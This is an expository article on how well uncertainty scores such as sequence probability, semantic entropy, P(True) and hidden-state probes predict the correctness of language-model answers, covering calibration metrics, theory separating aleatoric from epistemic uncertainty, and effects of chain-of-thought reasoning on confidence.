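# How well uncertainty scores predict correct answers when language models reason step by step or when several answers are valid

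## Uncertainty scores, correctness and how the two are compared

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The finished answer tends to read equally well whether it is right or wrong. An uncertainty score is a number, computed from the model or its outputs, that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A system with a good score can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Many authors instead use a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is right. The uncertainty score is then one minus the confidence.

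To test an uncertainty score, researchers collect questions with known answers, compute the score for each of the model's answers, and label each answer right or wrong. These correctness labels come from text matching, a second model acting as judge, or a person. The researchers then measure how well the scores predict the labels. They designed and tested most current scores on short questions with one right answer, where the scores predict correctness fairly well. Prediction is harder when the model reasons in writing before it answers, when several answers are right, or when one answer can be worded in many ways.

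### One question, ten replies

Suppose somebody puts the question "What is the capital of France?" to a rather weak model ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. Four replies are "Paris", two are "It's Paris", one is "The capital of France is Paris", two are "Lyon" and one is "It's Lyon". So seven replies mean Paris and three mean Lyon. (The replies, and the probabilities below, are invented.)

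Start with the token probabilities inside a single reply, the long one. Say the model gave "The" a probability of 0.1 as the opening word, since most replies open differently. It then gave "capital" 0.9, gave "of", "France" and "is" 1.0 each, and gave "Paris" 0.8, with the other 0.2 going to "Lyon". The sequence probability is the product of all these numbers:

P(y | x) = Π P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y the reply and yᵢ its i-th token. The product is 0.072. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues use one minus this product as their simplest uncertainty score, which would be 0.93 for our reply. Most of this high score comes from the choice of an opening word.

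The answer-token probability is the same product taken over only the tokens of the final answer. Each token's probability is still conditional on everything written before it. For our reply, this leaves out the opening word and gives 0.8.

Sequence probability also has a trouble with length. Five tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.59 and twenty such tokens to 0.12, though the model was no less sure of any one of them. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens L:

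(1/L) · ln P(y | x)

Undoing the logarithm gives a typical per-token probability, about 0.64 for our reply, and its inverse, 1.55, is the perplexity. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) instead uses *perplexity* for the average negative log-probability, which puts answers in the same order. Length normalisation is convenient but has little theory behind it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that it amounts to assuming that long replies are on average no more uncertain than short ones. That is sometimes roughly true, but on trivia questions, where the reference answer is a word or two, a long reply may be a bad sign, and normalising discards that information.

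Token entropy uses the whole distribution at a position instead of the one token that came out:

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v), summed over the tokens v of the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. It is 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) just before the last word of our reply, where "Paris" has probability 0.8 and "Lyon" has 0.2. It is 1.28 nats at the opening, where "Paris" has 0.4, "It's" has 0.3, "Lyon" has 0.2 and "The" has 0.1. To get one number per reply, people either average the entropy over positions (0.35 here, if "capital" had only one alternative) or take the maximum. With both methods, uncertainty about the opening word affects the score more than uncertainty about which city to name at the end.

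### Comparing the replies with one another

Unlike the scores described so far, which need no more than one reply, consistency needs several, because it is the extent to which sampled answers to the same question agree. The simplest version is the share of replies that give the most common answer, 0.7 in our example. Another is the average similarity over all pairs of replies, which depends on how similarity is defined. One definition is word overlap, the number of words two replies share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. It gives "It's Paris" and "It's Lyon" a score of one third even though they contradict each other, but gives "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which agree, only one sixth.

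Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, compares meanings. The procedure is to sample several replies, sort them into groups that mean the same, add up the probabilities within each group, and take the entropy over the groups:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the replies s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x), summed over the groups c

Replies are sorted by two-way entailment, so two replies share a group only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris" but not the reverse, so a strict test would separate them. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement. A small model trained to recognise entailment can check this. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that such a model was right 92.7% of the time on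 trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on questions about a conversation.

Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities. For them Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, propose a "discrete" form in which the probability of a meaning is simply its share of the replies. That makes our example easy to finish. Paris has 0.7 and Lyon 0.3, so

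SE = −(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.3 · ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

Ten replies with one meaning would give 0 nats, an even split between two cities 0.69, and ten different cities 2.30. If we treat each wording as a separate answer instead of grouping by meaning, the original ten replies give 1.47 nats, and more than half of that comes from differences in phrasing.

The 0.61 is a property of the question as put to this model, so it stays the same whichever reply we mark. Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten fairly random samples, then marked a separate reply, drawn with almost no randomness, as the model's best answer. A high score therefore means that the model's answers vary, but it doesn't by itself show that the marked answer is wrong.

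Semantic entropy scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the term covers more than one formula. The 2023 version averaged the log-probabilities of the sampled groups with equal weight, which would give 0.78 for Paris and Lyon instead of 0.61. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, explains that weighting each group by its probability gave much better results in practice. Vashurin and colleagues weight each group by its share of the samples and keep the summed sequence probabilities inside the logarithm.

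### Asking the model, and looking inside it

A model can also be prompted to rate its confidence in its own answer, in words such as "almost certain" or as a number such as 90%. This stated (or "verbalised") confidence requires only one reply and no access to probabilities, but it is often too high, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 papers on such scores.

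P(True) combines questioning the model with measuring its token probabilities. The prompt contains a proposed answer, along with some alternatives the model generated, and asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the "true" token, regardless of which token it outputs. The method seems to need a large model. On the two base models that Vashurin and colleagues tested, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, P(True) mostly did no better than chance.

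Finally there are probes. While it processes text, the network carries a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each token position. A probe is a small classifier that takes this vector h and outputs a probability that the answer is right, in the simplest case

p = σ(w · h + b)

where the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits the weights w and b on answers with known labels. Probes are cheap once trained, and they can pick up errors that sampling misses. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question on which a small model's sampled answers all agree on a wrong result. The semantic entropy is low, yet the hidden state lies close to the direction that goes with uncertainty. The price is dependence on the training questions. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its performance dropped.

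### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score can be good at ranking, meaning that it scores wrong answers higher than right ones, or well calibrated, meaning that its values can be read as accurate probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of calibration, in which about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

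Six invented answers show how the two can differ. The table lists three confidence values for each answer, so each uncertainty score is one minus the listed value.

| Answer | Label | Score A | Score A minus 0.28 | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 2 | right | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 3 | right | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 5 | right | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
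| 6 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| PRR | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| ECE | | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two wrong answers and four right ones make eight pairs. Score A orders every pair correctly except answers 4 and 5, so its AUROC is 7/8.

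The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, measures what one gains by throwing out the answers with the most uncertainty. Keep all six and 4/6 are right. Drop answer 6 and the share rises to 4/5, drop answer 5 as well and it falls back to 3/4, and after dropping answer 4 everything left is right. Averaged over the six steps, from six answers kept down to one, that is 0.87. Dropping answers at random would leave the average at 0.67, and a perfect ordering, with both wrong answers out first, would reach 0.91. PRR is the fraction of the possible gain that the score achieves:

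PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

which here is 0.20/0.24, or 0.83. (The average over steps stands in for the area under a curve.) A score that ranks worse than chance has a negative PRR. Unlike AUROC, PRR does not force every answer into right or wrong. It also works when the label is a grade, which is useful for summaries and translations.

The expected calibration error, ECE, ignores order and looks at values. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

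ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the bins m

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. With ten bins, all of Score A falls between 0.9 and 1. The average confidence there is 0.945, only two thirds of the answers are right, and the ECE is 0.28. Score A is a good ranker and a badly overconfident one.

Subtracting 0.28 from every entry keeps the order the same, so AUROC and PRR do not change, while the ECE drops to about 0.10. The constant score in the last column is the opposite case, which Liang and colleagues mention in a footnote. It is perfectly calibrated because it equals the overall share of correct answers, but it cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

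Ranking seems more basic than calibration. A researcher with some labelled answers can fix bad calibration by rescaling the scores, but no rescaling that preserves their order can fix a bad ranking. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, often works best for ordinary classifiers. Vashurin and colleagues fit a curve that converts raw scores into expected quality without changing their order. These repairs assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Calibration still matters a good deal when users see the score directly and must decide whether 95% is good enough.

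The type of score also determines which tests apply. A stated confidence of 90% means that about 90% of such answers should be correct, so ECE is the natural check. A semantic entropy of 0.61 nats is not a probability, so only ranking measures apply unless it is converted into one. Papers on the two kinds of score therefore often report results that can't be compared. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that test scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures, and some authors describe a ranking result as calibration.

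Farquhar and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores rank answers about a sentence long, using six open models and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC, 0.790, which means it put about one in five pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. P(True) reached 0.698, entropy without the grouping by meaning 0.691, and a probe 0.687.

### The recurring benchmarks

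A handful of question sets turn up again and again in this literature:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems whose reference solutions run to several steps.
- SVAMP is another set of word problems, at elementary-school level.
- TruthfulQA collects questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception.
- TriviaQA contains trivia questions, which researchers mostly pose without any supporting text.
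- Natural Questions comes from real Google searches; its open version, NQ-Open, keeps those that one can answer without a source text.
- AmbigQA takes questions from Natural Questions, many of which have more than one reading, and gives an answer for each reading.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects.

The choice of benchmark can determine the result. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, with five samples per question, while probes of the hidden state reached 0.77 to 0.92. Semantic entropy does poorly here because a model that has learned a misconception in training will repeat it every time, so its answers agree and the entropy is low. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method is meant for a different failure, which they call confabulation, where answers are wrong and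 change arbitrarily with the random seed. The three Lyons answers in our example are confabulations. If all ten answers had been Lyons, semantic entropy would have been zero even though every answer was wrong.

### What complicates the link

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, as when all ten answers are "Lyon". Three further complications come from how the model answers or what the question allows, and some of them make the answers vary even when none is wrong.

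Many models now produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, and models trained to write long traces are called reasoning models. The sequence probability then covers hundreds or thousands of tokens, only a few of which are the answer. The answer-token probability is conditional on the whole trace, including any mistakes in it. Length alone may make uncertainty scores less predictive. Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs by length and found that the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those longer than 210 characters. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.64 to 0.44, and one measure based on the similarity of sampled replies hardly changed. However, the long outputs came from different tasks than the short ones, so these figures cannot separate the effect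 of length from that of subject matter, or isolate the effect of reasoning.

Questions with several valid answers also break the link between uncertainty and correctness. If our question were "Name a city in France" and the same ten replies came back, the semantic entropy would still be 0.61 nats, but all ten replies would be right. When a clear question has more than one good answer, the resulting variety is called output variability. It differs from input ambiguity, where the question itself has several readings and needs clarification ("Who won the World Cup?"). In both cases, some of the spread comes from the question (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than from gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty), and a single entropy figure mixes the two. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), adding output variability lowered the PRR of 12 out of 16 scores for one Llama model and raised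 it for the other four, including semantic entropy.

Answers with the same meaning can also differ in wording. Liang and colleagues drew twenty samples for each of 3,000 TriviaQA questions from three models. On 59% to 67% of the questions, depending on the model, some replies with the same meaning were worded differently. TriviaQA answers are only a few tokens long, and a sentence or paragraph leaves far more room for variation. Grouping answers by meaning is meant to remove this variation from the uncertainty score, but it works only as well as the entailment test does. Correctness labels have the same problem, because the person or program marking an answer must recognise a correct one in unfamiliar words.

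## What theory says about spread and error

Wording is the easiest of these complications to treat exactly, because the entropy of a set of replies splits into one part for meaning and another for phrasing. The rule behind the split dates from the beginnings of information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon showed that the entropy of two events together equals the entropy of the first plus the average entropy that remains in the second for someone who knows the first:

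H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y | x)

Let the first event be the meaning C of a reply and the second its exact text S. Anybody who has the text also has the meaning, so the pair has no more entropy than the text alone. Therefore

H(S) = H(C) + H(S | C)

The left side is the plain entropy of the replies. The first term on the right is the semantic entropy, and the second is the average entropy of the wording within each meaning.

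The ten replies about the capital of France had a text entropy of 1.47 nats and a semantic entropy of 0.61. Seven replies mean Paris, in three wordings that occur four times, twice and once, with an entropy of 0.96. The three Lyon replies use two wordings, with an entropy of 0.64. The average of these two entropies, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.86, the difference between the text and semantic entropies.

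If correctness depends only on what a reply means, the 0.86 is noise, and noise of this size can reverse a ranking. A model that states one right answer in five equally common wordings has a text entropy of 1.61 nats. A model that splits evenly between a right city and a wrong one, always in a single word, has 0.69. Plain entropy ranks the first model as more uncertain, though it is never wrong. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the trouble with two models whose replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first model's replies are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the second's "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". Text entropy is 0.94 nats for both. Grouping by meaning leaves the first at 0.94 and brings the second down to 0.33. (Kuhn and colleagues print 0.31 and 0.16, because they divide each sum by the number of groups.)

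The identity requires every reply to have exactly one meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of semantic entropy. A reply such as "Paris, or possibly Lyon" violates it because the text does not determine a single meaning. Allowing such replies means subtracting a further term, H(C | S), from the right-hand side. The identity also does not rule out an indirect link between varied phrasing and error. A model might vary its wording more on questions it gets wrong, and only measurement can show whether it does.

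### Several right answers

Taking out the wording leaves the entropy of meanings, which may still have nothing to do with error. Suppose a question has N right answers and a model gives each of them equally often. Every answer then has a probability of 1/N, and

H = −N · (1/N) · ln(1/N) = ln N

Heat, fuel and oxygen are all right answers to "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" A model that gives each a third of the time is always right, yet its entropy is 1.10 nats. A model that picks at random among three cities, including Paris, when asked for the capital of France has the same entropy but is wrong two times out of three. The highest possible entropy for N answers is ln N, so a model that spreads its answers evenly over N right ones has the worst possible score for that number of answers. With ten right answers, that score is 2.30 nats.

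This is the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, explained in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of extra training data would improve on a forecast of 50%. All 1.10 nats are aleatoric in the fire-triangle case and epistemic in the blind guess. The coin analogy is a little loose, since the facts about fire are not random and only the writer's choice among the right answers varies.

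### What entropy guarantees when one answer is right

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, turn the distinction into a formula. They write p for the model's distribution over meanings and p* for the true distribution of answers, and define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two. Adding and subtracting the entropy of p* splits it in two:

−Σ p*(y) · ln p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

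KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) · ln(p*(y) / p(y))

The sums run over the possible answers y. H(p*) is the aleatoric part. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and positive otherwise. Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic part because they assume that the model could in principle represent p*, so more training could remove any mismatch.

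If two answers are equally right and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total uncertainty is 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 is aleatoric and 0.51 epistemic. Sampling estimates the entropy of the model's own distribution, which is 0.33 nats and matches none of these three values.

If only one answer, y*, is right, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p(y*), the loss that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text. For the weak model that outputs Paris 70% of the time, it is 0.36 nats. Under this condition, Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy and epistemic uncertainty are positively related, though the guarantee is stronger in one direction than in the other.

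Their Theorem 3.1 deals with high entropy. A distribution with high entropy cannot put most of its probability on any single answer, and that includes the right one. For K possible answers and an entropy of at least δ, no answer can have a probability above the α that solves

−α · ln α − (1 − α) · ln((1 − α) / (K − 1)) = δ

The left side is the entropy when one answer has probability α and the others split the remaining probability evenly. The right answer has probability at most α, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln α. With three possible answers and an entropy of 1.0 nat, α is 0.55, so a sampled reply is right at most 55% of the time and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.60 nats. The bound weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten answers and the same entropy, the right answer can have a probability as high as 0.78, and the lower bound falls to about 0.25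 nats.

Even a firm lower bound on error limits only how often individual sampled replies are right. If Paris has a probability of 0.55 and two other cities have 0.225 each, a majority vote over many samples will still almost always return Paris.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is below 0.325 nats, some answer must have a probability of at least 0.9. When that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most −ln 0.9, or 0.11. When it is wrong, the right answer has 0.1 at best and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30. Nothing in p distinguishes the two cases. Theorem 3.2 therefore limits how often the bad case can happen, by way of the model's average loss L over all the questions. Every confident error costs at least 2.30 nats of loss, so a model with a low average loss cannot make many. In general, with γ as the least probability that the top answer can have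 at an entropy of δ (which must not exceed ln 2), and EU for epistemic uncertainty,

Pr(EU ≤ −ln γ | H(p) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) · Pr(H(p) ≤ δ))

Suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats and 80% of the questions have an entropy below the threshold. The bound is then 1 − 0.3 / (2.30 · 0.8), so at least 84% of the low-entropy answers are safe. At an average loss of 1.5, the guarantee falls to 19%, and above 1.84 the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only for models that do well on the questions being asked. The loss on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, may be too high for the bound to mean much, so the poor result for semantic entropy in *The Confidence Manifold* doesn't contradict the theorem.

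Tomov and colleagues checked the theorems by plotting entropy against epistemic uncertainty on TriviaQA, treating each question as having a single right answer. For Gemma 3 12B, the points reached down to the lower bound from Theorem 3.1, and few had both low entropy and high epistemic uncertainty.

### When the number of valid answers is unknown

Both theorems require H(p*) to be zero. Without that condition, no function of p can separate the two kinds of uncertainty (Proposition 3.3 of the same paper). This is because, for any prediction p, the true distribution might be p itself, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero, or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the least probability. In the second case, the epistemic uncertainty is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is at least ln K because the smallest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K.

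Suppose a model says "Elsa" half the time and "Anna" half the time. If the question is "Name one princess in *Frozen*" and the true distribution is also even, the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero and every reply is right. If the question is "Which princess in *Frozen* has magical powers?", only Elsa is right, so the epistemic uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and half the replies are wrong. In both cases the entropy is 0.69 nats and the top probability is 0.5, and any other score computed from p alone is also the same. More samples do not help distinguish the two cases, because they only make the estimate of p more precise.

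One might hope to do better with an ensemble, several models that answer the same question. The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then the mutual information:

MI = H(average prediction) − average of the members' entropies

Mutual information (MI) is large when the ensemble members are individually confident but disagree. Since MI cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, a high value implies high entropy, and Theorem 3.1 applies as before if there is only one right answer. The theorem fails when there are several. Suppose three models are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle. The MI is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers, but the average prediction is split evenly over three right answers. If p* is also even, the divergence is zero.

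So two quantities that are both called epistemic uncertainty can be at opposite ends of the scale. According to *Position* (2026), authors often treat epistemic uncertainty as what remains after the aleatoric part, which has led to more and more competing interpretations.

Proposition 3.3 covers only functions of p. The question itself, the hidden state and the model's behaviour under other prompts can all hold further information. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this on a small scale with a model of about 100 million parameters, trained on invented questions. Some questions had an answer that was drawn at random once and then kept fixed, while the others had a new answer drawn each time they came up. On one question of each kind, the model gave nearly the same probabilities to both answers. But when the prompt already contained an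 answer, the model adopted it for the question with a fixed answer and ignored it for the other. Tomov and colleagues also have only experiments on hidden states, not a theorem. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, they found that most scores of every kind ranked epistemic uncertainty little better than chance.

The trouble is also less with aleatoric uncertainty as such than with not knowing how much of it there is. An appendix to the same paper considers a p* that is known to be even over K answers. The epistemic uncertainty then follows exactly from the model's probabilities:

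EU = −ln K − (1/K) · Σ ln p(y)

For two answers, this is zero when the model splits 50/50 and 0.51 when it splits 90/10. Here low entropy, rather than high entropy, is the warning sign. A user who knows that a question has many good answers could use this, but a general-purpose system also receives questions with only one, and neither kind is labeled.

### Distance from the true distribution and the correctness of a reply

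These results are hard to apply to correctness labels because KL(p* ‖ p) measures how far the model's whole distribution is from a reference distribution, while a user receives one reply and wants to know whether it is right.

For the question about a princess in *Frozen*, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often English Wikipedia contains each fact. They found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, hence 0.67 and 0.33. Suppose a model answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1%. It is always right, and its epistemic uncertainty is

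0.67 · ln(0.67 / 0.99) + 0.33 · ln(0.33 / 0.01) = 0.89 nats

That is more than twice the 0.36 for the model that outputs Lyon as the capital of France 30% of the time. The divergence is infinite for a model that always outputs "Elsa".

The choice of reference makes this worse. Another example from Tomov and colleagues asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. The reference weights each drug by how often an encyclopedia mentions it, but few patients would want a system to suggest drugs on that basis. Tomov and colleagues defend the counts as a stand-in for the distribution of the training data, which an ideal model would reproduce, but concede that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution as data grows.

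The link does hold in the other direction. Write V for the set of valid answers and p(V) for the total probability that the model gives them. Merging all valid answers into one can only lower the divergence, and this yields

KL(p* ‖ p) ≥ −ln p(V)

An epistemic uncertainty of 0.1 nats therefore guarantees that at least 90% of sampled replies are valid. A small value rules out frequent error, but a large one may only mean that the model repeatedly gives the same right answer. If only one answer is right, the two sides of the bound are equal, which may be why work on TriviaQA pays so little attention to the difference.

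p(V), the probability that the model assigns to adequate responses, looks like the better target for judging replies. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) proposes this measure and illustrates it with imaginary models that answer "What is a date?", a question with several readings. One model spreads its probability evenly over different answers that are all adequate, and another spreads it just as evenly over answers that include inadequate ones. Semantic entropy is at its maximum for both. A third model mostly repeats the same nonsense and gets a low semantic entropy. p(V) ranks the three as a user would. To estimate it, Ilia and Aziz sample replies and count the share that a judge accepts, where the judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. The method's weakness is that it needs a judge that can recognise a valid answer, and people want uncertainty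 scores because valid answers are hard to recognise.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives a more general reason to prefer p(V). It argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is used to mean too many things, and that researchers should derive a measure of uncertainty from the decision being made and its loss. Here the decision is whether to accept one reply, and the loss depends on whether that reply is right. Matching p* matters for other purposes, such as getting a model to reproduce the range of human answers.

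### Summing over reasoning traces

So far p has been the model's distribution over answers to a question. When the model writes a reasoning trace z before its answer a, that distribution is a sum:

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(a | x, z), summed over all traces z

The formula weights each trace by how likely the model is to write it. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, build a sampling method on it and stress that a single completion shows only one of many possible traces. The answer-token probability is P(a | x, z) for that one trace, so it leaves out the trace's own probability, P(z | x), and all the other traces the model might have written.

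Suppose 60% of a model's traces end in answer A and 40% in answer B, and that by the end of every trace the model gives 0.99 to the answer it has reached and 0.01 to the other. Then

P(A | x) = 0.6 · 0.99 + 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.598

The answer token has a probability of 0.99 whether the model answers A or B. If A is right, 40% of replies are wrong, but they get the same token score as the right ones. Sampling many traces and counting the answers gives estimated probabilities of about 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

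This follows from Shannon's general rule that knowing one event never raises the average entropy of another. The entropy of the answer given the trace is therefore, on average, no higher than the entropy of the answer over all traces. In the example, the first is 0.056 nats and the second is 0.674. The difference of 0.618 nats is uncertainty about which way the reasoning will go, which is resolved by the time the model writes its answer. Both entropies describe the model when it reasons first, so they don't predict what its token probabilities would be if it answered without a trace.

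*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, calls the mechanism "implicit answer conditioning". In one example, the right answer to a measuring question is 2 inches. As the model's reasoning drifts towards 3, the probability of "3" rises above what it was without reasoning. A high token score then means the answer agrees with the model's reasoning. Welch and colleagues report that such scores mostly got worse at ranking once models reasoned, while consistency held up.

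Sampling several replies does not solve the problem unless the method also compares their answers. Some methods draw ten replies, take the negative log-probability of each answer given its own trace, and average the results. Welch and colleagues point out that this average can be low even when the answers differ. If six traces end in A and four in B, and each answer has probability 0.99 given its trace, the average is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while consistency is 0.6.

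Using the probability of the whole text, including the trace, does not help either. The trace then has the same role as wording in the first derivation. The entropy of the full text is the entropy of the answer plus the entropy of the trace given the answer, and the second term is large whenever a problem has many routes to one solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced an alternative: sample traces, discard them and take a majority vote over the answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its full text. On GSM8K, with Google's PaLM model, accuracy was 74.1% with these weights and 74.4% without. The probabilities were nearly the same for all the sampled texts, so they could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

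This assumes that only one of A and B is right. If both are valid, every reply is correct, so the token score of 0.99 is the better guide and the 0.6 from sampling is too low. Comparing traces can therefore understate confidence, because it counts different valid answers as disagreement, whereas conditioning on one trace can overstate it by hiding disagreement between traces.

### What agreement between samples can show

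Even with one right answer, a share of 0.6 is only an estimate, and a perfect estimate could still mislead. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate these two sources of error. If p is the true probability of an answer under the model and n the number of samples, the expected squared gap between the sampled share and the correctness label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is

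p · (1 − p) / n + (p − label)²

With p = 0.6, ten samples and a right answer, the first term, the sampling error, is 0.024 and the second is 0.16. With a hundred samples, the first term falls to 0.0024 and the second doesn't change. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, p is 1 and the label is 0, so the sampling error is 0 and the second term is 1, the largest possible error. Semantic entropy is zero in this case, as with ten replies of "Lyon", while epistemic uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues define it is infinite.

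A score can still be calibrated despite some errors of this kind, if they are rare enough across questions. For example, among questions where the most common answer has a share of 95%, that answer can be wrong on one in twenty. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of when to expect calibration. If the most common meaning has a share of 70% on some questions but is right on only 60% of them, the model could lower its training loss by giving all wordings of that meaning slightly less probability. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is perfect exactly when no improvement of this kind is possible. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that after training, no such improvements remain that would be easy to learn.

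An improvement of this kind is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among meanings. It can plausibly do this when asked for a capital city, but usually not when given a hard maths problem, because it needs the reasoning to reach an answer it could not have produced at once. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after a chain of thought. It also gives none for models further trained by reinforcement learning, because that training optimises a reward instead of the likelihood of text. On GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict from the question alone how the model's answers would divide, and the model was better calibrated where the add-on did well.

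The theory does not predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident. The models trained only to predict text were underconfident after reasoning. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, though it often had only a weak plurality.

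## Experiments that switch written reasoning on and off

If the sum over traces describes language models correctly, a model that reasons before it answers should give its final answer a high probability whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers can test this by asking the same model the same questions twice, once telling it to give only the answer and once telling it to reason first.

### Multiple-choice questions

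Multiple-choice exams make it easy to compare answers with and without written reasoning, because the final answer is a single letter in both cases. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the more than 15,000 questions in MMLU. They used two prompts, one requesting only the letter and one requesting at least three steps of thinking before the letter. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

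Reasoning generally raised accuracy, and it raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models. This probability rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. Part of that difference may be because right answers already had higher probabilities and so had less room to rise. Even in subjects such as history and moral disputes, where reasoning hardly changed accuracy and often lowered it, the probability of wrong answers rose considerably.

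The effect on calibration varied more. The table gives the ECE for all questions, then for only those where a model chose the same letter under both prompts.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same letter, direct | Same letter, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
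| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, calibration got worse in five models and better in the two from OpenAI, presumably because their accuracy rose more than their confidence. The last two columns remove the effect of accuracy gains by including only questions where the model chose the same letter under both prompts, so its correctness stayed the same and only the probability could change. On these questions, ECE rose in all seven models, though by only 0.02 in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma.

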